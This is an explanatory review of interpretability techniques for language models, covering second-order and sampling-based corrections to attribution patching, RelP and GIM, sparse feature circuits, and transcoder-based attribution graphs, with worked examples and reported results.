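The query-key fix and GradDrop each repair one known failure of attribution patching. Researchers can also estimate the error directly, whatever its cause, and correct for it. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed using the second derivative of the metric to do this. Four months later, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposed patching a few components exactly and using the errors in their gradient estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

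### The first term the gradient leaves out

For a single number a that changes by d, the first term that attribution patching drops is ½M″(a)·d². A head's activation is a vector, so its second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H. The entry Hᵢⱼ records how quickly the gradient for the i-th number changes as the j-th number moves. If δ is the vector of changes, the dropped term is

½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ.

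Zhang and Wang patch each head's output before the output matrix. In GPT-2 small this is a vector of 64 numbers, so H has 4,096 entries. The experimenter can get the sum without computing any of them individually:

1. Compute the gradient g of the metric, as in attribution patching, and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, which is a single number, and compute its gradient with respect to the activation. The result is the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product.
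3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, and halve it.

The second-order estimate requires one more backward pass than attribution patching. For example, if M(a) = a³ and a goes from 1 to 2, the true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. The second derivative at 1 is 6, which adds ½ · 6 = 3 and brings the estimate to 6.

Splitting the move into smaller steps, and computing a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each, reduces the remaining error. With steps from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2, the estimates are 2.25 and 4.5, which sum to 6.75. Using two steps instead of one cuts the error from 1 to 0.25. In general, the upper bound on the error falls with the square of the number of steps, as long as the second derivative changes smoothly along the way.

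The second-order term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

score = |½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |gradient estimate|.

A score near 0 means the correction is negligible. A score of 1, as in the cubic example, means the correction is as large as the estimate. A researcher can compute the scores without activation patching, then correct only the components with high scores.

#### A gradual bend and a sharp one

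Two earlier examples show when this works. In the first, raising an attention score by 8 increased the weight on that position from 0.001 to 0.749. In the second, f₀ in the small network went from 0 to 2 with x at 0, and its two effects cancelled.

| | Attention weight | f₀ in the small network |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.748 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.008 | 2 |
| With the second-order term | 0.040 | 2 |
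| With five second-order steps | 0.784 | 0.4 |
| Reliability score | 4.0 | 0 |

The softmax is nearly flat at a weight of 0.001, but it bends gradually, and its second derivative there is almost as large as its first. One step still greatly underestimates the true effect, but the score of 4 correctly shows that the gradient estimate is useless. Five steps give an estimate within 5% of the true effect.

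In the small network, the second-order term is zero because f₁ is flat at the starting point and bends sharply at h = 1. The score is therefore 0, which indicates a completely reliable estimate even though the estimate is badly wrong. Using five steps helps, but only because the last two gradients are taken beyond the bend. Averaging plain gradients at the same five points would give the same 0.4. Zhang and Wang's guarantees assume that there are no sharp bends. This is an extreme case, since the usual activation functions in current language models are smooth, but a smooth function can still be so flat in places that the score does not detect the bend beyond them.

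### Large gains on names, small gains on facts

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models with up to 9 billion parameters, using the log probability of the right answer as the metric. Their main measure, top-5 error, is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest effects under activation patching, divided by the range of the true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
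|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, correcting the estimate in a single step more than doubled the error. The activations changed so much between the two prompts that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicted the curvature further along, and the correction overshot. Taking three or more steps fixed the overshoot.

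Estimates for factual recall barely improved in either model, and curvature alone doesn't seem to explain why. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients for one head at a time, which should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. With ten steps, the error on factual recall in Pythia-410M was still 63.91%. Using more steps didn't help on the indirect object task in the same model, where the error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. Some of the remaining error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between the quantity they estimated and the quantity they measured, but they don't identify a source.

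The correction reduces the median error over all heads much more than it reduces top-5 error, which covers the heads that matter most. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median from 4.1% to 1.1%, but top-5 error only from 68.65% to 65.58%. The paper's tables show that the reductions of 72% to 90% reported for heads are reductions in median error, although the paper's text describes them as reductions in top-5 error.

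#### The case of L4H11

In GPT-2 small, the correction recovered a head whose effect attribution patching had greatly underestimated. L4H11 is one of the previous-token heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, though Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head. Across 50 indirect object prompts, activation patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The gradient estimate was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so a researcher who verified only the top 20 heads would have missed it.

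One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, a clear warning, although the true error was 3.4 times the estimate. With the correction, the top 20 estimates contained all of the true top 20 heads, only one more than the 19 found by attribution patching.

### How many false alarms the score gives

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. At their recommended threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It flagged 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate was a little over twice as likely as average to be bad.

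Many of the mistakes involve components whose activations hardly differ between the two prompts. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest differences, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in every model they tested. Researchers can apply the same filter because they know the size of each difference before patching.

The best threshold depends on the purpose. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, correcting only heads with scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of the computation. In a test on three other models, a threshold of 0.3 selected only 7% to 19% of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by 10% to 30%. Most of the possible improvement was in components that scored below the threshold.

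### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. They also say that earlier fixes fall short because they use only local curvature. The first conclusion is true almost by definition for attention head outputs. These outputs are next multiplied by the output matrix, which is a linear operation, so any error must arise later.

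For MLP neurons, the evidence points the other way. A neuron applies a function f to its input z and outputs n = f(z). The chain rule splits the second derivative of the metric with respect to z into two parts:

M′(n) · f″(z) + M″(n) · f′(z)².

The first part comes from the neuron's own function and the second from everything after it. Zhang and Wang compared the whole expression with f″(z) alone and found that the two differed in size by a factor of 2 to 66, with a correlation of 0.04. But this comparison leaves out M′(n), which varies from neuron to neuron and can be positive or negative, so we can't infer much from the low correlation about which part is larger.

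Their other results are a better test. Patching a neuron before or after its nonlinearity has the same true effect, but only the estimate made before the nonlinearity has to approximate it. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% before the nonlinearity and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% before and 6.2% after. Most of the error for these neurons therefore came from their own nonlinearity, and researchers can avoid that error by patching the neuron's output, as Kramár and colleagues did.

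Zhang and Wang also describe earlier fixes inaccurately. The query-key fix is local, but it recomputes the softmax exactly, so it can handle a change of any size. GradDrop, as Kramár and colleagues define it, blocks the gradient through one later layer at a time, so it depends on the downstream network. Zhang and Wang instead describe it as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes. They reimplemented the method themselves, so their results for it may not reflect the original.

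### Why a correction can cost more than a measurement

Using one extra backward pass for all the heads would keep the added computation small. Zhang and Wang describe doing this by changing all the heads together, computing one product Hδ, and reading each head's correction from its part of the result. However, that part includes that head's interactions with all the others.

Suppose the metric is M = a · b, and both a and b go from 1 to 2. Patching a alone raises M from 1 to 2, and the gradient predicts this change exactly, so the right correction is zero. The joint product gives a correction of ½ because H includes the dependence of a's gradient on b. With this correction, a and b each score 1.5. These scores sum to 3, the effect of patching both, so the joint product has divided the combined effect between a and b instead of correcting the estimate for patching each one alone.

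In a large model, a head's interactions with other heads can be much larger than its own curvature, which is the quantity of interest. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured both for 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B on the indirect object task, the median head's interactions had a combined size 77 times its own curvature. Randomly choosing whether to change each head forwards or backwards makes the interactions cancel on average, but the resulting estimate is very noisy.

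Computing a separate product for each head avoids the problem, but activation patching gives a head's exact effect in one forward pass. In the same model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches run in batches. The table shows results for the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three layers, on the indirect object task. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true effects, so these percentages aren't comparable with top-5 errors.

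| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| One-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP, with 256 exact patches | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of all 14,336. The timings depend on the hardware and the code, but the gap is wide enough that curvature is hard to recommend for correcting individual neurons. It is still useful for flagging unreliable estimates, and possibly for corrections where exact patches are difficult to batch.

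### Measuring a few components to correct the rest

An exact measurement reveals both the true effect of a component and the error of its gradient estimate. If other components have similar errors, one measurement can improve many estimates. Guided-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, divides a budget of 256 exact patches for each layer into two parts:

1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons chosen at random from each group. These 64 neurons are the pilot sample.
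2. Find the median error in the pilot sample.
3. Use the remaining 192 patches to verify the neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimate for every neuron that remains unmeasured.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors are very large. Suppose five neurons have effects that exceed their estimates by 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40. Adding the median, 3, to every estimate lowers the total absolute error from 52 to 39. Adding the mean, 10.4, would raise it to 59.2.

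On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17% on the indirect object task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual recall. These reductions are relative to using the same computing time to verify the largest estimates with exact measurements. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%.

Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B, so a researcher who wants only the most important neurons gains nothing from the correction. It matters more to someone who needs accurate values for the whole layer. On the indirect object task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to reach an average error of 1%, while verification alone took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, verifying 32 neurons reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, and Guided-AP took longer. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, with an error of 1.2%.

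#### When the errors share a sign

Adding the same amount to every estimate helps only if most of the errors are in the same direction. If half of the estimates are too high and half are too low by similar amounts, the median error is close to zero, and the 64 pilot measurements would have been more useful for verification. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. The correction still lowered the error on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task, so it doesn't need such strong agreement every time.

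The sample also has to represent the unmeasured neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which a researcher would verify anyway. This made the other estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the error for the indirect object task on Gemma-2-9B.

#### Correcting averages over many prompts

The error in a head's gradient estimate also tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of heads on 50 calibration prompts, then added each measured head's average error to its mean gradient estimate over 100 new prompts, with no exact patching on the new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. Only 13% and 18% of the heads, respectively, had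 any calibration measurements, so a small group of heads must have caused most of the error.

Averaging the measured effects alone would have given 6 to 15 times the error of this method across the models and tasks. A head's effect can vary widely between prompts while the error of its gradient estimate stays fairly constant. In that case, the gradient captures the variation and the calibration measurements correct the constant error.

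The correction improves a head's average only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. If the average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, while a correction of 0.25 leaves 0.15. On the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the method failed this condition and raised the error by 52%. This probably happened because Zhang and colleagues measured each head on the prompts where its gradient estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts were not typical. Choosing prompts at random would avoid that bias but would use more measurements on heads with little effect.

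Past errors can also guide which heads to verify on a new prompt, based on the size of the errors regardless of sign. If a head's error alternates between +1 and −1, its average error is zero, so a correction would do nothing, but verifying the head would remove an error of size 1 every time. With 16 exact patches per prompt, choosing heads this way lowered the error by 12% on the indirect object task in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, for the same total computation over a projected 10,000 prompts. Over only 100 prompts, the benefit never made up for the computation spent on calibration.

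### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods keep the formula for attribution patching but change the rules for calculating the gradient, so they take about as much compute as attribution patching. Neither adds exact measurements or second derivatives.

#### RelP

RelP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It treats the rescaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as Nanda had suggested. Its other main change is to activation functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by a gate Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient accounts for changes in both x and the gate, but RelP holds the gate fixed and uses Φ(x) in place of the slope.

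The gate and the slope can differ greatly. GELU reaches its minimum near x = −0.75, where its slope is close to zero but the gate is about 0.23. If a patch raises x from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by 2.12. The gradient predicts almost no change, and RelP predicts 0.62, which is still much too low but would keep the neuron from falling to the bottom of the ranking. The rule makes no difference in the small network, because the gate in f₁ is fully closed at the starting point and RelP's coefficient is therefore zero, the same as the slope.

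Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, then 0.97 | 0.98, then 0.96 | 0.20, then 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, then 0.85 | 0.46, then 0.97 | 0.01, then 0.96 |
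| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, then 0.77 | 0.94, then 0.96 | 0.91, then 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, then 0.55 | 0.40, then 0.57 | 0.47, then 0.62 |

RelP's largest gains are for whole MLP layers and the residual stream, where attribution patching was weakest. One is for MLP0 in GPT-2 small, which Nanda had singled out as a failure of attribution patching. RelP did slightly worse than attribution patching on attention outputs in that model. Its correlations in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, were only 0.55 to 0.62, so researchers would still need to verify results on models of that size. The rules also depend on the architecture. For example, Qwen2 and Gemma2 multiply two signals inside each MLP and need an extra rule that halves the gradient there.

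#### GIM

Edin and colleagues designed GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together. GIM changes the backward pass in three ways, one of which is to hold the rescaling factor in layer normalisation constant, as RelP does.

Another correction is to halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query 4x and a key 5x, with x = 3. The score is 12 · 15 = 180, and setting x to zero would remove all of it. The gradient with respect to x is 120, so the usual estimate is 3 · 120 = 360. This is double the true change because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct value of 180.

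The remaining change deals with self-repair inside an attention head, where two positions hold the same information and either can replace the other. The gradient for the attention score at position j is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where s is an attention weight and g is the gradient with respect to that weight. If the positions with large weights have equal g, their terms vanish, and only positions with tiny weights contribute. GIM recomputes the weights for the backward pass after dividing all the attention scores by 2, which makes the weights more even. Suppose three positions have scores of 6, 6 and 0, with g equal to 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first score is then 0.0006 with the true weights and 0.012 with the flattened ones, about 19 times larger. Edin and colleagues found this kind of self-repair in every input they examined.

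By design, GIM gives a high score to a component whose removal alone would change nothing. When Zhang and Wang tested it on single heads, its top-5 error was significantly higher than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.71% and attribution patching's was 18.07%. Halving the gradient may be partly responsible, because a single head's output often affects a query much more than a key, or the reverse, and the gradient then needs little or no reduction. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for such cases. On a broader error measure for heads in Pythia-410M, GIM did better than attribution patching (2.6% against 4.4%), so its errors seem to be mainly on the heads with the largest effects.

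### Accurate components and faithful circuits

A circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so the effects of joint changes matter more than when a researcher patches one component at a time. Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank edges and tested the resulting circuits on the *MIB* benchmark. Each task's score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, after subtracting the result for an empty circuit, averaged over circuits of many sizes. GIM's average score over eleven model-task combinations was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP.

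The table combines their results with those of Zhang and Wang, who ran the same test with the five-step correction applied to one edge at a time. EAP-IG scores similarly in both papers, so the comparison is reasonable. Edin and colleagues list results for exact patching, which measures every edge separately, in only three of these six combinations.

| Model and task | Exact patching | EAP-IG | Five-step correction | GIM |
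|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 2.30 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 1.21 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | – | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | – | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | – | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

Exact patching has no estimation error, yet in Qwen2.5-0.5B its circuits scored lower than those of every other method in the table. More accurate estimates for single edges therefore don't reliably produce better circuits. The five-step correction improved on EAP-IG in five of the six cases, but GIM, the least accurate method on single heads, matched or beat it in all of them.

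A higher score does not necessarily mean closer agreement with the full model, however. A score above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because they leave out edges that work against it. On the benchmark's other score, which measures departure from the full model in either direction, GIM was about level with EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues object that this second score ignores the sign of each estimate and penalises a method for finding edges with strong negative effects. They also do not settle when a joint estimate is the right one. GIM assumes that any upstream change affects all the interacting attention scores together. They call this assumption naive and suggest that future methods first estimate whether it holds.

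## Gradients and interventions on learned features

A precise score for an attention head or neuron has limited use if that component does several unrelated jobs. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, spread across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. Researchers train auxiliary networks to find these directions, called features, and then patch the features instead of the neurons.

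### Splitting an activation into features

The most common such network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is the direction of one feature, and f is how active that feature is on the current token. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE does not capture. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so most features are zero on any given token.

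*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs for the six-layer model Pythia-70M, with one for the embeddings and one in each layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each of the 19 SAEs has 32,768 features, for a total of more than 600,000. Only about 1,900 are active on an average token, but a ten-token sentence has about 19,000 active features. Activation patching would need a separate run for each one on every prompt pair, even before testing any connections between features.

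### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues treat every feature and every reconstruction error, at each token position, as a node, and score each node with the usual gradient estimate. The gradient for a feature is the dot product of its direction v with the gradient for x, so one backward pass gives the gradients for all the features. If there is no counterfactual prompt, they estimate the effect of setting each feature to zero.

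The calculation has to hold the error ε constant. The error is x minus the reconstruction, so if it could change, any change to a feature would change the reconstruction and the error by opposite amounts, leaving x the same and giving every feature a gradient of zero. With ε held constant, features can have nonzero gradients and ε gets its own score. A circuit can then include an error node wherever the SAE's reconstruction leaves out something important.

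The plain gradient was usually accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, much as Nanda had found for MLP0 in GPT-2 small. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps, which was computationally feasible in a six-layer model.

An edge's score is the product of three numbers: the change in the upstream node, the gradient of the downstream node with respect to the upstream one, and the gradient of the metric with respect to the downstream node. If the upstream feature rises by 2, each unit of that rise adds 0.5 to the downstream feature, and each unit of the downstream feature adds 3 to the metric, the edge scores 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. When an edge connects the residual streams of neighbouring layers, some of this influence passes through attention or MLP features that have their own edges. If 0.3 of the 0.5 passes through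 those features, subtracting that part leaves 0.2, and the direct edge scores 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2.

#### A circuit for verb agreement

One task uses sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" rather than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. The circuit for this task has 86 nodes and two routes. In the first route, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. The second starts the same way, but features that detect the boundary of the clause help carry this information to the end of the clause. The circuit shares more than 85% of its features with the one for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars".

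To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to that node's average value at the same position. They don't do this in the first two layers, because features there respond to specific words and the test sentences use different ones. On a scale where 0 is the model with every node averaged and 1 is the full model, the 86-node circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so this account of the two routes covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

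Other feature circuits did better. Averaged over four kinds of sentence, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. A neuron circuit of under 100 nodes would therefore recover much less on average than a feature circuit of the same size, though perhaps not on the athlete sentences.

The comparison favours features in two ways. First, an error node contains a vector of 512 numbers, so it can do much more than one neuron, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely reduced the feature circuits' performance. Second, Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including those of the residual stream. The hidden neurons of an MLP may be better units because each has its own nonlinearity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron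 Basis* (2026) argues that small circuits exist among neurons too.

However, people found features easier to understand than neurons. Machine learning researchers gave the top features for this task an average interpretability rating of 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the top neurons.

#### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then tested whether a circuit could help fix a model. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The circuit for its decisions had 67 features. The researchers inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero, in a procedure they call SHIFT.

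The table gives accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should have a gender accuracy of about 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
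| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the same biased data, yet the retrained classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Removing neurons worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced labels to choose which ones to remove. The feature edit is stronger evidence for the features than the faithfulness scores are, because it changed the classifier's behaviour on new cases as expected from the feature labels. But gender is easy to recognise in a biography, and a person inspecting features might miss a less familiar cue.

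### Making contributions linear

SAE features are awkward for tracing a computation through an MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit must either include all those neurons or rely on a gradient that may hold only for the current prompt. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features replace the MLP's computation instead of describing the result.

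In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained versions with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was very confident.

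That is not close enough for studying a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights, the rescaling factors in layer normalisation, and the transcoder's error at every layer and position, then use these values as constants in the local model. The local model's output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold below which a feature stays at zero.

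The contribution of one feature to another's input is now linear:

contribution = (activity of the source feature) · (weight between the two features).

The weight is a gradient that stays constant as the source changes, so the estimate has no curvature error. Suppose a feature receives 1.0 from a source with activity 2 and weight 0.5, 0.3 from a token's embedding and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is 1.1, and setting the source to zero lowers it by exactly 1.0. The feature's activity can change by a different amount. If its threshold is 0.4, the remaining input of 0.1 is too small to activate the feature, so its activity falls from 1.1 to 0.

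An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. It can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They drop the signs, scale the contributions into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The total influence over routes of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. Because influence is calculated without signs, two opposing routes add up instead of cancelling. A node like f₀ in the small network would stay in the graph, but its influence would not predict the effect of patching it.

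#### Why the exactness stops at the replacement

The contributions are exact only for the local replacement model. If an experimenter removes a feature from the original model, the attention weights and rescaling factors can change, and the neurons in the real MLPs respond. The transcoder's error would also change, but the local model treats it as constant. Ameisen and colleagues compare their model to a Taylor approximation, which can be inaccurate away from the point around which it is computed.

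The cross-layer transcoder may also reach the right output in a different way from the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", when transcoders were trained separately for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over many layers. The cross-layer transcoder compressed the repeated Copenhagen features into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does work through mutual reinforcement, the graph omits it.

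Researchers therefore have to perturb features in the original model. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, compares the graph's predictions with ablations in the original model, because perturbations inside the local replacement model agree with the graph by definition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers replaced a Texas feature with a California one and the model answered "Sacramento". It argues that the test was partly independent of the transcoder that supplied the features, because the original model produced the answer.

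### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the attribution graph shows several parallel routes. In the route for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other routes approximate the sum, with features for numbers near 30 and near 59 leading to features for a sum around 92. Together the routes produce 95.

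Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of similar features to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the features for a final 6 also suppressed the rest of the last-digit route, but left the size routes mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results therefore support the separation between the routes better than they support this explanation of the wrong answers.

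The perturbation method makes some of these successes easy to achieve. Ameisen and colleagues calculate new MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold them fixed, keep the attention weights at their original values, and let the model recompute only what comes after. If feature A contributes directly to feature B, suppressing A is then almost certain to lower B, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation behind the graph. The experiment properly tests the graph only when it checks whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the output. Ameisen and colleagues also usually perturbed many features together and chose the layer range with the largest effect.

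Their broader measurements avoid some of these choices. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on each later feature with the graph's predicted influence. The rank correlation was 0.72, though this ignores whether each effect was positive or negative. In the 18-layer model, they compared how perturbations changed whole activation vectors in the original model and the local replacement. One layer after a perturbation, the cosine similarity between the changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement fell steadily over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more, so short chains in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

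### How often the graphs predict interventions

Attribution graphs have no reliable overall success rate. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no independent audit of their faithfulness. It cites a 2025 estimate from Anthropic researchers that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this reflects how useful the researchers judged the graphs to be, not how often the graphs' predictions were correct.

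The most detailed test so far concerns a simpler kind of graph, which uses gradients to connect SAE features in neighbouring layers. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero in two small Pythia models and recomputed the next layer exactly. The SAEs keep only the 16 or 32 features with the highest scores on each token and set the rest to zero. In 74% to 89% of cases, removing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept. A graph built from the originally active features misses every feature that becomes active after the removal, because it assigns no change to inactive features.

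On the main pair of SAEs, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. When Li applied the predicted changes to the scores of all the features, active or not, and selected the top 16 again, the error fell to 0.121. Zhang and Wang had left open how much error an SAE's own nonlinearity adds to a gradient estimate. In this case, it accounted for most of the error. With an SAE that keeps every positive score, and so has no sudden jumps, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075.

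Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li inserted the predicted features into the model on a verb agreement task and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the corrected graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

This happens because the SAE's description can change much more than the activation it describes. If two features have nearly equal scores, a small change in the activation can make the SAE drop one and keep the other. The reconstruction then jumps, but an almost opposite change in the reconstruction error offsets it. Li's test held that error at its old value, so the whole jump entered the model. The corrected graph is therefore better for predicting which features will be active, but the ordinary graph predicted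 the output better on this task. For finding only the changed features, exact recomputation was faster than the corrected graph, taking 2.9 milliseconds rather than 10.3 for 48 interventions on the same GPU.

The graph also depends on which SAE a researcher trains. Li trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one SAE's graph from another's. Li recovered 85% of the graph by squared size using all of the second SAE's features, but 47% using only its active features. Most of the loss involved features just below the cutoff.

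Transcoders have a similar problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are individual neurons "in disguise". It also reports that models with transcoders match the original model's output less closely than models with sparsified versions of the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons, but their neuron baseline simply set weakly active neurons to zero.

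### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attends to one position rather than another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that freezing attention makes the direct effects exact but leaves out how features influence the attention patterns.

Sometimes the graph omits the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name, but it omits the step that makes this an induction task, matching the second "Aunt" with the first. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

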